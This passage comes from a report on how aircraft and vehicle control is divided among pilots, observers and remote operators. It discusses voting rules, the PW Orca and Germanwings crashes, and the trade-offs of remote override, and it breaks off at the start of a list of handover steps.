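These results are hard to combine because "double check" can mean several things. In one version, Pfeiffer (2020) notes, one nurse reads out the prescription while another checks the label, and then they swap. This is very different from two people making separate calculations. Pfeiffer therefore recommends that reviews report which type of check each study used.

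Evidence from one nuclear operator supports the Berlin researchers' worry about routine work. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes a safety review that their consultancy supported for a company licensed to run UK nuclear sites. Two-person checks there had become superficial. Staff paid less attention, assumed that someone else would spot any mistake, and sometimes did not challenge someone more senior. The review did not compare these checks with checks by one person, so it can't show how many errors the second person caught or caused.

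In *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Children's Hospital Association, 2021), a hospital team argues that a second checker can even make the first more likely to err. If so, some of the mistakes the second person catches would not have happened without the backup. This is possible, but the tests of it are less worrying. In the sequential experiments in Berlin, people who went first did not reduce their effort.

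### Remedies that researchers have tested

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Expecting individual feedback | Pairs in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* regained their advantage over one person |
| Hiding the first person's findings | No social loafing in the 2022 and 2024 experiments, but in 2024 pairs did about as well when the second person could see the marks |
| Training about automation bias | Fewer errors of commission but no fewer errors of omission, according to Skitka and colleagues |
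| Making pilots accountable for their performance | No significant effect in an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) |
| Giving each person different duties | Proposed, but not tested in the Berlin experiments |
| Giving each person a different display | Proposed, but not tested in the Berlin experiments |

The results for feedback and accountability seem to conflict. Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on pilots in airline-type cockpits with electronic displays, and it made no significant difference. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps the imposed accountability added little to what these pilots already felt. Or careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making pilots feel more accountable would not help. The feedback result comes from a laboratory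 task, and none of these studies has shown that it lasts through months of routine flights.

It would also be difficult to give observers feedback in a real aircraft, because failures are so rare that an observer might work for years without one occurring. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans, so that screeners see threats more often. An operator could similarly plant faults in a simulator, and could also record whether each person made the required checks.

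Blinding suits a separate inspection better than a shared cockpit, where the observer can see and hear what the pilot is doing. It is more feasible at the remote station. For example, the operator there could work out the aircraft's position from her own data before hearing the pilot's estimate.

Giving the pilot and observer different duties might reduce social loafing because neither would duplicate the other's work. But if the pilot watches only the airspeed and the observer only the engines, neither can catch what the other misses. Showing them the same quantity on different displays would keep that backup and might protect against a misleading symbol or a faulty screen. This would work best if the displays also used different sensors.

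Adding more people is not an obvious remedy either. In a calculation by Scott Sagan, each new person makes everyone about 15 percent less reliable. A team of two or three is still better than one person, but larger teams eventually become worse.

### What the second person must do to recover an error

D. M. Clarke's 2005 theoretical framework for human redundancy can be summarized as four conditions for recovering an error. The second person must notice that something is wrong, judge correctly what it means, speak up or act, and do so in time.

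The overall chance of recovery is the product of the chances of the separate steps, with each chance calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(recovery) = P(notice) × P(judge) × P(speak or act) × P(in time)

Suppose, for illustration, that recovery takes four steps and each succeeds nine times in ten. Recovery then succeeds in 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of cases. If the pilot misses 100 of every 1,000 failures, the observer would recover about 66 of them and leave 34. A designer who counted only the observer's 90 percent chance of noticing would expect 10 to remain.

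The Berlin experiments mainly test whether people notice a problem. The pilots in Sarter's study had the right display in front of them but did not understand what it meant, which is closer to a failure of judgement. At the nuclear operator, deference to rank affected whether people spoke up. A junior observer in the example aircraft might see the pilot descending, know that it is too early, and still hesitate to correct her.

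Time pressure makes it harder to keep the pilot and observer independent. Watson and Sides distinguish independent verification, in which someone checks a component later and away from the person who set it, from peer-checking, in which two people work side by side to prevent mistakes. Separation makes it less likely that one person's expectations will mislead the other, but a later check helps only if the mistake can still be corrected. A technician may be able to return to a valve the next morning, while the observer may have only seconds to respond to a dive, so he has to watch at the same time as the pilot. Pairs also worked at the same time in the Berlin experiments where a second person helped least.

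## Why does each position hold only part of the control?

Each position holds only part of the control because a command that can prevent an accident can usually cause one too. If stopping is safe, designers can let several people stop the vehicle. They usually give steering to one position at a time, because two people steering at once may send the vehicle somewhere neither intended. A remote operator is better placed to choose a destination than to steer by hand, because they see everything slightly late.

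### Any one may act, or all must agree

The simplest case involves two data links rather than two people. In *Cyber Safety and Security for Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Driscoll, Roy and colleagues (2017) study an airliner with one pilot aboard and a supporting crew on the ground. If the ground crew's commands travel over two independent links, a receiver on the aircraft can compare the two messages. When the messages differ, at least one is wrong, but the receiver cannot determine which.

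The designer can have the receiver act on a message from either link, which engineers call an OR rule. This favours availability, since a command still gets through when one link fails, but the aircraft will sometimes carry out a wrong command. Under an AND rule, the receiver acts only if both messages match. This favours integrity, but a fault on either link blocks every command. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that two links can provide availability or integrity but not both. A system that needs both must have at least three links, so that two good messages can outvote a bad one.

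The same rules apply to people with stop buttons. Suppose each person misses a needed stop one time in ten and stops the vehicle needlessly on one trip in a thousand. If they act independently, all three miss a needed stop with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. If two of the three must press, the stop fails when exactly two people miss it or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The table gives the results for each rule.

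| Who must press | Probability of missing a needed stop | Probability of a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| One person, with no backup | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Either of two people | 0.01 | about 0.002 |
| Both of two people | 0.19 | 0.000001 |
| Any one of three | 0.001 | about 0.003 |
| Any two of three | 0.028 | about 0.000003 |
| All three | 0.271 | 0.000000001 |

With two people, the OR rule reduces missed stops but doubles needless ones, while the AND rule reduces needless stops but nearly doubles missed ones. Only the two-of-three rule reduces both compared with a single person.

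Letting any one of three people stop the vehicle isn't the best rule for every vehicle. If one trip in 10,000 needs a stop, then over a million trips this rule would miss 0.1 needed stops on average and cause about 3,000 needless ones. Requiring two of the three to agree would miss 2.8 and cause about three needless ones. Letting anyone stop the vehicle is therefore better only if a missed stop does more than about 1,100 times as much harm as a needless one. This may well be true of a slow shuttle bus, where a needless stop delays the passengers by a minute and a missed one could kill a pedestrian, but it would not be true of an aircraft whose stop button cut the motors.

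The calculation leaves out the time spent waiting for a second person to press, which could be too long if the aircraft is diving. It also assumes that mistakes are independent, but a pilot and an observer misled by the same display can outvote a remote operator who has the right information. Under the OR rule, that operator could still stop the vehicle alone.

### Stopping and steering

Several people can share a stop control because their commands don't conflict. If the pilot and the observer both press stop, the vehicle responds as it would if only one of them had. Because anyone with the control can stop the vehicle, it keeps going only while they are all willing to continue.

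Steering is different because it isn't a yes-or-no choice. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle, and the person at the wheel swerves left while a remote operator swerves right. Either command would avoid the obstacle, but averaging them would send the car straight into it. An AND rule, which acts only when both people agree, would ignore both commands.

Designers usually let one position steer and give the others a way to stop the vehicle or take over. Voting suits three human operators poorly because they would rarely turn a wheel by the same amount at the same moment. It works for three flight computers because they calculate their commands from much the same data, so those working properly produce nearly the same commands. Designers still have to decide whose command prevails if two positions both claim control.

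European law divides control similarly for autonomous mobile machinery, which moves around a work area without an operator's constant attention. Under the EU Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026), a remote supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine's own control system must keep performing its safety functions while the supervisor gives orders. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate.

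The supervisor may give these orders only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting a machine, but it also covers stopping. Read literally, it would prevent a supervisor whose only camera had failed from stopping the machine remotely, leaving her to rely on its automatic protection. Machines placed on the market under the previous directive before 20 January 2027 remain subject to it, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

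Remote driving on public roads sometimes uses a similar division, with a remote driver steering and a safety driver ready to intervene. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 occasions in Las Vegas when safety drivers intervened because of a remote driver's performance. The safety drivers clearly had an active role, although the count alone can't show how many crashes they prevented.

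### When no setting is always safe

An AND rule is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Driscoll and colleagues give the example of an airliner's landing gear, which must be up for high-speed flight and down for landing. If two links send conflicting commands and the receiver rejects both, the gear stays where it is, which is safe if the aircraft is cruising with the gear up but not if it is about to touch down. Picking one command at random would be no better, so Driscoll and colleagues use three controllers for such equipment.

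Circuit breakers are even harder to control from the ground. If faulty wiring could start a fire, the safe setting is off, but a breaker that supplies an essential instrument must stay on. Engineers can't simply take a majority vote of three breakers, because each one physically carries or blocks the current. They commonly use four, for example in two parallel branches with two breakers in a row on each. The other breaker on a branch can then cut the current if one sticks closed, and the other branch can carry it if one sticks open. Each breaker needs its own control signal, and an airliner has many breakers. Driscoll and colleagues expect this to make adding full ground control to existing aircraft prohibitively expensive.

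Mobile machinery avoids much of this difficulty because it can usually stop where it is. Under the EU regulation, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if it doesn't receive a validation signal within a set time. A designer can't apply that rule to an aircraft in flight, so the software in the illustrative two-seater would have to keep flying the aircraft after losing the link, unless the pilot took over.

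Whoever is flying should have the controls that have no always-safe setting, because the right setting depends on what the aircraft is about to do. An observer with a separate gear lever could lower the wheels if the pilot forgot, but could also raise them just before touchdown. If the pilot is conscious, the observer can provide much of the same protection without that danger by asking the pilot to check the gear.

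If the only pilot aboard collapses, someone on the ground may need far more than a route and a stop command. Driscoll and colleagues list other controls a remote crew might need, including electrical power, fuel distribution, brakes, de-icing and radios. Misuse of each has contributed to a catastrophe. Connecting the ground station to all of them would also give previously independent systems a common cause of failure.

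A connection that lets the remote station control the aircraft in an emergency may rarely be needed, which lowers the availability it requires, but its integrity matters on every flight. An unconscious pilot can't switch it on, so it must always be ready, and a fault could then send a wrong command during a normal flight. Limiting what the remote station can control reduces the harm from such a command, but also limits what the ground crew can do to rescue the aircraft.

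### The trade-off between delay and authority

Driscoll and colleagues divide aircraft control into three layers. The flight management system stores the planned route, the autopilot maintains a heading, altitude and speed, and the flight controls move the aircraft directly. Each layer sends commands to the one below it. A remote station that connects at the flight-planning layer can tolerate more delay, because equipment aboard makes the rapid corrections. But the station has less authority, since anything that interferes with the autopilot or the flight controls can stop the plan from working.

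If a pilot has a seizure and jams a rudder pedal with his foot, as Driscoll and colleagues say has happened, sending a new route from the ground won't free the pedal. To overcome the jam, the remote operator would need a connection to the flight controls, where a late command can do the most damage.

The total communication delay in uncrewed aircraft operations is estimated at up to a couple of seconds. If an aircraft is descending at 3 metres a second and the delay is two seconds, it will be 6 metres lower when the operator's correction takes effect than it was in the picture she responded to. Seeing no response at first, she may pull harder, then realise she has pulled too far and push back. Each late correction can make the next error larger. By contrast, a two-second delay in an order to return home only makes the aircraft start back two seconds later.

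Steering is even harder when the delay varies. Earlier research cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) found that remote drivers handle small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. A driver can learn to steer slightly early if the delay stays the same, but not if it keeps changing.

Cars have the same problem at lower speeds. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports delays of up to 750 milliseconds between a steering command and the vehicle's response, partly because of the steering system itself. The paper considers the system safe only below 20 km/h. In 750 milliseconds, a car travels about 4 metres at 20 km/h and about 21 metres at 100 km/h.

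The US Air Force used to divide control of Predator flights between two crews. A crew in the United States flew the mission by satellite, while a crew near the runway handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link. A pilot quoted by AFCENT, the Air Force's command for the Middle East, gave the satellite delay as the reason.

Automatic take-off and landing can remove the need for a local crew. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Demonstrates SATCOM Launch and Recovery Capability for MQ-9B* (2018) describes a test of this on the company's newer MQ-9B. According to AIN's *GA-ASI Demonstrates Satcom Launch and Recovery* (2018), a crew about 300 miles away taxied the aircraft and started six automatic take-off and landing events using only a satellite link. Equipment aboard made the rapid movements. Six events reported by the manufacturer, like Joby's 44 hours of flying, are too few to show how often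 such a system would fail.

Setting goals also has a drawback, because they can take an operator longer to enter. In *NASA's UAS Integration into the NAS*, Fern, Rorie and Shively summarise a simulation in which pilots at a ground station followed air traffic controllers' instructions using waypoints, autopilot settings or a hand-operated stick and throttle. These three methods correspond roughly to the three layers.

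| How the pilot gave the command | Average time to start responding | Average time to enter the change | Average time to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 6 seconds | 33 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Autopilot settings | 1 second | 9 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Stick and throttle | 4 seconds | 1 second | 27 seconds |

Autopilot settings were almost as quick as the stick, so they may be a good compromise for a remote station. The waypoint screen was much slower, but a better design might have reduced the 33 seconds that pilots spent entering a change. Even then, a remote operator who can only edit a route would struggle to avoid another aircraft at the last moment, so the illustrative aircraft would have to rely on the pilot or the software for that.

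Better equipment aboard can also make direct steering more tolerant of delay. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, Ding and Eskandarian (2026) simulated a car whose controller turned the remote driver's commands into a path and corrected any departure from it. In a lane change at 60 km/h, the car strayed at most 0.19 metres from the centre of the new lane with the normal delay of around 60 milliseconds. With a delay of 500 milliseconds, it strayed up to 0.39 metres and took longer to settle.

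The simulation used a simple control program instead of a human driver, so it can't show how well a person would cope with half a second of delay. The result is also consistent with the argument for setting goals from a distance. The remote driver has a steering wheel, but her commands describe a path, and the car makes the fast corrections needed to follow it.

More direct control takes more staff. Some estimates suggest one ground crew could handle five aircraft, but Driscoll and colleagues think this could be true only in benign conditions, with the crew controlling the aircraft through flight planning or perhaps the autopilot. Direct flight control would probably need one crew for each aircraft. They suggest connecting the ground station at both a high and a low control layer, and keeping one extra crew for an aircraft that needs continuous control. A centre responsible for 20 aircraft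 would then need 20/5 + 1 = 5 crews, plus another to cover breaks. That would be too few if two aircraft needed direct control at once.

### The PW Orca accident

On March 25, 2025, a 39-kilogram delivery drone called the PW Orca crashed in a country park in Warwickshire, England, after a switch meant mainly for use on the ground cut its motors in flight. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) described the accident in its October bulletin. Nobody was aboard, but four people had separate roles in the flight, and an emergency response team was also on duty at the landing site.

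| Role | Location | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | The operator's base, some miles away | Control the flight from a computer, disarm the drone, or end the flight by parachute |
| Safety remote pilot | The landing site near a hospital | Fly manually, arm or disarm the drone, or end the flight by parachute, but only within range of a handheld controller |
| Pad manager | The take-off site on a farm | Command take-off and landing |
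| Visual observer | About midway between the sites | Watch the drone and its surroundings, and warn the pilot by radio |

Disarming the drone removed power from its motors and disabled remote control, so that people could approach it safely after landing. The drone normally disarmed itself, but the manufacturer had added manual switches in case this failed, for example after an abnormal landing. A separate command ended the flight by cutting the motors, opening the parachute and putting the drone into a spin to reduce its forward speed.

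The crew had completed five flights between the hospital and the farm, about 1.5 nautical miles apart. After each landing, the two pilots were supposed to set their controllers to "disarm", then back to "arm" before the next take-off. On the sixth flight, the safety remote pilot's controller was still set to "disarm". This had no effect at first because the farm was out of the controller's range. Fifty-two seconds after take-off, the drone came within range, received the disarm signal and shut down its motors.

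The manufacturer had foreseen this situation and intended the drone to ignore a disarm signal when it first came into range, responding only if the switch then moved to "arm" and back. But a software update in November 2024 had added a 200-millisecond filter to remove brief glitches from the controller's signals. The manufacturer did not test the update with a drone flying into range of a controller set to "disarm". When it ran that test after the accident, the drone disarmed immediately.

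None of the four people could save the drone. The shutdown had also disabled the parachute, so neither pilot could open it, and it could not open automatically as it normally would once the drone was falling faster than 2,000 feet a minute. The visual observer could only speak on the radio, and the pad manager's take-off and landing control was no use without motors. The drone stalled and fell from 60 metres into woodland open to the public. It hit nobody, but the AAIB judged that a person in its path would probably have suffered serious or fatal injuries.

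The safety remote pilot's switch followed an OR rule, meaning it could disarm the drone without the remote pilot's agreement. That rule suits a drone tangled in something on the ground, where a quick shutdown protects people nearby. In flight, the same command disabled the motors, remote control and parachute together. An AND rule, requiring both pilots to agree, would probably have prevented this shutdown, since neither meant to disarm the drone, but it could also delay a shutdown on the ground.

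Allowing the disarm command only on the ground would avoid that compromise. The manufacturer told the AAIB that it was considering a software change to prevent either pilot from disarming the drone in flight. They could still end a flight by parachute, which brings the drone down under control if it is high enough. The manufacturer's minimum height for this was 60 metres, the height at which the drone had been cruising.

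The manufacturer also argued that the safety remote pilot was unnecessary. Operators in eight countries flew the Orca, and only this one used the position. Without the extra controller, this accident would not have happened in the same way. That supports the earlier argument that a backup can create new failures. But the manufacturer's own software had removed the protection against a misplaced switch, and it's impossible to tell from one accident how many others a safety remote pilot might prevent. The operator grounded its Orcas, added a check that the two controllers' switches match, and began reviewing whether to keep the position.

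## Who prevails when the pilot and the remote station disagree?

The designer decides who prevails, usually years before any disagreement. If only the pilot and the remote station can command the aircraft, the designer can protect it from a hostile pilot or from a hostile remote station, but not from both. Driscoll and colleagues argue this about single-pilot airliners with ground support. The argument is weaker if a third party also has a say in who flies, though adding one has drawbacks.

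### Seven divisions of authority

Driscoll and colleagues describe seven ways to divide authority between the pilot and the ground crew.

| | Who commands | The other party | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pilot | Ground crew on standby | Something must detect that the pilot has collapsed and give the ground crew more authority |
| 2 | Pilot | Ground crew acting as second pilot | The ground crew may need live video, which takes a lot of radio capacity |
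| 3 | Ground crew | Pilot acting as second pilot | Commands must arrive quickly and with a steady delay |
| 4 | Ground crew | Pilot on standby, perhaps eating or napping | The pilot needs longer to take over if the link fails |
| 5 | Ground crew | Pilot incapacitated | The pilot may still press or jam the controls |
| 6 | Ground crew | Pilot hostile or suicidal | The system must block every way the pilot could bring down the aircraft |
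| 7 | Pilot | Ground crew hostile | The ground crew may be able to take control from a pilot who is flying safely |

The ground crew in the last row may be malicious, but an intruder could also be impersonating them, or a faulty component could be sending commands that appear to come from them.

An extra person in the cockpit doesn't necessarily create another division of control. Driscoll and colleagues treat an untrained person who only carries out the ground crew's orders as a "biology-based actuator", in effect a piece of the ground crew's equipment.

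### The argument for a single final authority

The central argument has five steps.

1. If the pilot and the ground crew send conflicting commands, one of them has to prevail.
2. A designer might want the pilot to prevail in some emergencies and the ground crew in others. Someone or something must then decide which kind of emergency this is.
3. Whoever makes that decision also decides who flies, and so already has final authority.
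4. Engineers therefore settle the final authority when they design the system, and it stays the same for the life of the design.
5. If the ground crew have it, nothing protects the aircraft from a hostile ground crew. If the pilot has it, nothing protects the aircraft from a hostile pilot.

Suppose the pilot of the example aircraft pushes the nose down while the remote station orders a climb. She may be suicidal, or she may be avoiding another aircraft while an intruder controls the remote station. The aircraft receives the same two commands in both cases, so a rule that always favors the same source will be wrong in one of them.

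Driscoll and colleagues add that a single-pilot airliner would have this problem even if its designers ignored the possibility of a hostile pilot. The UK recorded 36 incapacitated crew members in 2004 and 32 in 2009, or roughly a 0.25 percent chance per pilot per year, so someone must be able to take over. They conclude that coping with incapacitation is not much easier than coping with malice, because a pilot with dementia or a seizure may move the controls in ways that look deliberate.

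That conclusion seems too strong, because a system could rescue an incapacitated pilot without being able to stop one who is determined to resist. A pilot who has fainted doesn't resist, and one having a seizure doesn't look for another switch when the first stops working.

### The Germanwings crash

On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. According to the French investigation (BEA, *Final Report*, 2016), the captain left the cockpit about three minutes after the aircraft levelled off at 38,000 feet, and 29 seconds later the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest the aircraft accepts.

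| Time since the altitude change | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 min 54 s | A controller asks what altitude the flight has clearance for and gets no answer |
| 3 min 38 s | Someone outside the cockpit requests entry on the door's keypad |
| 4 min 39 s | Knocking on the door begins |
| 7 min 45 s | A military controller starts calling |
| 8 min 37 s | Violent blows on the door begin |
| 9 min 48 s | The ground-proximity alarm sounds |
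| 10 min 13 s | The aircraft hits the mountain |

Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001. On this aircraft, the cabin crew could enter an emergency code if they suspected the pilots had collapsed. A buzzer would sound in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and the door would then unlock for five seconds. Someone inside could prevent this by moving a switch to "lock", which kept the door shut and disabled the keypad for five minutes.

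Whoever was inside the cockpit thus had final authority. A rescuer could get in if the pilots were unconscious, but not if a conscious pilot refused. Three years earlier, the same principle had protected passengers on a JetBlue flight. The captain became incoherent, left the cockpit and tried to use his code to get back in. Passengers restrained him, and the first officer landed safely with help from an off-duty captain. A door that always opened for the captain might have prevented the Germanwings crash, but it would also have let the JetBlue captain return.

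BEA reached a similar conclusion about doors to the one Driscoll and colleagues reached about remote control: "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." It considered fingerprint access, a key that a pilot leaving the cockpit would carry, and moving the door to put the lavatory inside the secure area. Each would have weakened security or added cost for little security benefit. BEA judged an attack from the cabin the greater threat and recommended no change to the door.

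Three days after the crash, the European aviation regulator EASA recommended keeping two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant in the cockpit could open the door and might deter a suicidal pilot. But BEA's list of earlier events includes a Royal Air Maroc crash in 1994 in which the co-pilot was present but could not counter the captain's actions. In a Japan Airlines crash in 1982, the co-pilot pulled on the controls while the captain pushed them forward with both hands.

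By 2017, German airlines wanted to drop the rule, according to The Local's *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash* (2017). Their association said the rule made crews open the cockpit door more often, which might let an intruder in. That risk is plausible, but in 2015 an EASA task force knew of no reported incident caused by having a cabin crew member in the cockpit.

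All eleven of BEA's recommendations concerned medical care, medical confidentiality and support for pilots. Aviation medicine commonly accepts a 1 percent annual risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. BEA argued that this reasoning fails if a pilot acts deliberately. It suggested a limit of 0.01 percent for mental disorders that could lead to such an act, but acknowledged that this might be hard to achieve.

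### Proposals for taking control from the ground

In April 2015, Klaus-Dieter Scheurle, the head of Germany's air traffic control agency, proposed that the industry consider systems for taking control of an aircraft from the ground in an emergency. According to Bloomberg (2015), he said drones had shown that the technology was available, but that such a system would need certification and was "something for the next decade".

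Pilots' unions objected to remote control, and the German union told Reuters (2015) that it was open to abuse and that the pilots in the cockpit had all the information. NATS, the UK air traffic control provider, asked who would be accountable and under what conditions anyone would activate the system. *Pontifications*, a Leeham News trade column, raised practical problems, such as how a remote pilot would talk to the cabin crew and how an operator would find ground staff qualified on every type of airliner.

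The Germanwings crash shows how hard the decision to take over could be. When the controller's first question went unanswered, 7 minutes 19 seconds remained before the crash. The silence could have meant a broken radio. The descent could have meant a loss of cabin pressure, because pilots who lose pressure descend quickly to reach breathable air and may be too busy to talk. In that case, overriding them and holding the aircraft at high altitude could have killed the people aboard.

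The aircraft was transmitting its selected altitude, but French controllers' screens did not yet show it. Seeing it would have helped, because a target of 100 feet over the Alps is much harder to explain innocently than a descent alone. The co-pilot had also selected 100 feet several times on the previous flight, while the captain was out of the cockpit, so an alarm for implausible settings might have given an earlier warning.

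The objection that pilots have all the information is therefore weaker in this case, since the captain was locked out and people on the ground could have had the decisive fact. But they would also have needed a way to intervene. The co-pilot left the autopilot on throughout the descent, so a remote operator connected to it could have reset the altitude. The co-pilot could then have switched the autopilot off and flown by hand, and the operator could have stopped him only by overriding the flight controls.

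### Can a limited override protect against both?

One way to limit an override is to let the pilot refuse it, as pilots can with the emergency door code. The remote station would request control, an alarm would sound, and the request would succeed unless the pilot cancelled it within 15 seconds. This would help a pilot who had fainted, and an alert pilot could block a hostile remote station. It would not stop a suicidal pilot, because the pilot would still have final authority.

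The designer could instead let the remote station impose only one fixed manoeuvre, such as a climb away from the ground. An intruder could cause an unnecessary climb but could not choose where the aircraft went. It would also be harder for a suicidal pilot to descend into a mountain. The remote station would have final authority over the climb, and the pilot over everything else.

This would reduce both dangers but remove neither. An unwanted climb could put the aircraft in the path of another, and a pilot could prevent the manoeuvre in other ways. On the EgyptAir flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, for example, someone in the cockpit also shut down the engines. Letting the remote station override more commands would block more of these methods, but it would also give an intruder more ways to endanger the aircraft.

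Requiring two remote stations to agree makes a false override less likely. Suppose each station would send one on one flight in a million. If the stations failed independently, both would do so on one flight in a trillion. With the β of 0.1 used earlier for the share of common-cause failures, both would do so on about one flight in ten million, which is only ten times less often than a single station. An attacker could also target both stations. The second station could send just a short confirmation over an independent link, but the pair would still have final authority. Either station could also block a rescue by failing to respond.

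Another approach is to let software on the aircraft decide. Schmid and Stanton (2019), in *A future airliner's reduced-crew*, describe systems from SAFEE, a European research project on aircraft security. One detects suspicious activity, and another assesses the threat and can determine that the crew are no longer in control. A third disables unauthorised commands, and a fourth plans a route to a secure airport and lands the aircraft. Software that checked where each command would take the aircraft could, in principle, reject a dangerous one from either the pilot or the ground. But the software would then have final authority, and a fault could lock out a pilot who was flying safely.

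In an aircraft with an observer, the pilot, the observer and the remote station could decide who flies by majority vote. No single hostile person could then prevail. The observer and the remote operator could remove a suicidal pilot, and the pilot and the observer could reject a hostile remote station. Driscoll and colleagues' claim that one design cannot handle both cases therefore depends on having only two parties.

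The vote could fail if the pilot overpowered the observer or if, as with voting on a stop, a shared faulty reading misled the majority. The vote-counting equipment would need to be able to disconnect the pilot's controls, which conflicts with the FAA's condition that the pilot of an optionally piloted aircraft can always override remote control. On the Germanwings flight, the captain would have needed a device for voting from the cabin, which hijackers on other flights could try to seize.

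### The security cost of a remote override

A remote override gives attackers a new way to reach the controls. People have already sent false instructions to aircraft by radio. Driscoll and colleagues report 18 UK cases in 1999 of people posing as air traffic controllers. They say US officials acknowledge only that it happens "several times a year". Some strikers did the same during the US controllers' strike of 1981.

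In another case, an Air France captain said his aircraft received six false instructions on a flight from Japan, after he reported by radio that an electrical fault had disabled half his cockpit electronics. He believed the sender chose his aircraft because of that report. Driscoll and colleagues say there were indications that North Korea was responsible, but they give no further evidence.

These cases show that some people are willing to interfere with flights, but not that they could break into a protected data link. All the cases involved messages to pilots, who could question or refuse an instruction. A false override command would act on the aircraft directly, and the pilot might have no way to refuse it.

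#### Authentication and encryption

The aircraft therefore needs to check who sent a command. Authentication confirms that a message came from someone with the right cryptographic key and that nobody has altered it. Encryption for secrecy prevents outsiders from reading the message. Authentication matters most for an override command, although secrecy can also help. The Air France captain suggested that encrypting his report of the electrical fault might have prevented the false instructions.

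Someone has to issue the keys, distribute them securely and cancel them. Driscoll and colleagues imagine an aircraft owned by a leasing company, rented by an airline to a charter firm and flown by a crew from a rival airline. Any of these parties, or the manufacturer, might claim the right to supply the keys. Some countries also restrict encryption or require government access to the messages, so an aircraft may have to change keys at a border without losing its link.

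Encryption adds some delay because many methods process data in blocks. A typical block has 128 bits, and the extra data for starting the encryption and checking the message might add 64 more. On a slow link carrying 2,400 bits a second, an assumed speed for this example, the delay in each direction would be

(128 + 64) / 2,400 = 0.08 seconds

A complete exchange, with flight data going down and a command coming back, would take 0.16 seconds longer, or 0.32 seconds longer if each side also sent encrypted acknowledgements. On a link carrying a million bits a second, the added delay in each direction falls to about 0.0002 seconds. Encrypting the data also takes computing time, but on a fast link the total added delay may be small compared with the other delays in remote control.

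Variation in that time can matter more than the average, because an early command does not make up for a late one. Many encryption methods, for example, are slow to start after a key change. Driscoll designed an encryption method for such systems, so he knows the problem well but also has an interest in emphasising it.

Authentication does not protect against a hostile ground crew with valid keys, or an intruder who controls their computers. Driscoll and colleagues argue that ground staff might be more likely than pilots to turn hostile, because they would not die in the crash and could attack several aircraft. That would depend partly on how operators selected and supervised ground staff.

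#### A shared interface

The equipment that receives the remote commands is a danger even without an attacker. It connects aircraft systems that were previously independent, so a single fault in it could send wrong commands to all of them at once, with much the same effect as a coordinated attack.

Driscoll warns in his slides, *Cyber Safety & Security for Reduced Crew Operations*, that this could create a single point of failure for the entire aircraft. The interface would need to be more dependable than equipment built to Level A, the most demanding grade in aircraft design.

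A remote override must be very dependable to prevent more losses than it causes. As a rough calculation, suppose a pilot deliberately tries to crash one flight in 100 million, and the override would save half of those flights. It would then prevent five losses per billion flights. Driscoll and colleagues put the chance that a single computer chip fails at about one in ten million per hour. If one chip's failure could bring down the aircraft, the override would cause about 100 losses per billion one-hour flights, 20 times as many as it prevented.

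The assumed rate of deliberate crashes is invented, but such crashes are very rare. Schmid and Stanton count 17 known cases involving large aircraft in aviation history. Engineers can design the interface so that no single chip failure is catastrophic, but that requires the costly redundancy described earlier. Driscoll suggests that a remote override might be acceptable sooner for cargo flights, small commercial operations or restricted routes.

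Schmid (2018), in *Towards a Future Airline's Reduced-Crew*, is more optimistic about a design with a remote co-pilot. Her models predict that it would withstand a suicidal pilot and other security threats. These predictions are only theoretical, and she recommends testing them in simulations with a ground station.

### Does the person aboard take more care?

Another argument for letting the pilot prevail is "shared fate", meaning that she will suffer the consequences of a mistake. Joslin, in *Remote control*, worries that a remote pilot will accept more risk because a crash won't hurt them. He quotes US military drone crews who sounded detached as they lost their aircraft, including one member who said, "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky."

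The quotations are weak evidence about passenger flights. Nobody was aboard those drones, so the crews were risking equipment, and a remote pilot responsible for passengers might behave differently. People also make strange remarks under stress, and a few selected transcripts can't show whether remote pilots take more risks than pilots on board.

Joslin also cites studies in which remote pilots flew less aggressively when their station reproduced the aircraft's motion. He proposes adding vibration, engine noise and even the smell of smoke to create a "virtual shared fate". But a remote pilot in a moving seat is still in no danger, so the studies may show that remote pilots fly more gently when they can feel what the aircraft is doing. That would be a good reason to improve the station, but little evidence about the effect of fearing death.

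In Travelweek's *Aviation safety experts weigh ground functions to override pilots following Germanwings crash*, the aerospace engineer Todd Humphreys argues that anything pilots control from their seats could be controlled as well or better from the ground. Remote pilots would avoid jet lag and could have specialists in the same room. That argument assumes the remote crew has a working link and enough information, and both are least certain in some of the emergencies where help would matter most.

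Pilots share their passengers' fate, which gives them a reason to be careful and supports giving them the final say on ordinary flights. But shared fate offers no protection from a pilot who wants to die, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. Joslin accepts such deliberate acts as the exception to his argument.

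## What can go wrong when control changes hands?

Control can be lost during a handover even if everyone is competent and all the equipment works. The position that takes over may send a command that nobody intended, or there may be a period when nobody is flying.

### The steps of a sound handover

Suppose the back seat of the example aircraft also had a stick and throttle, and the pilot wanted the observer to fly for a while. A sound handover would have five steps.

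1. **The receiver is present and informed.** The observer is in his seat, and the pilot tells him the height, speed, route and anything unusual.
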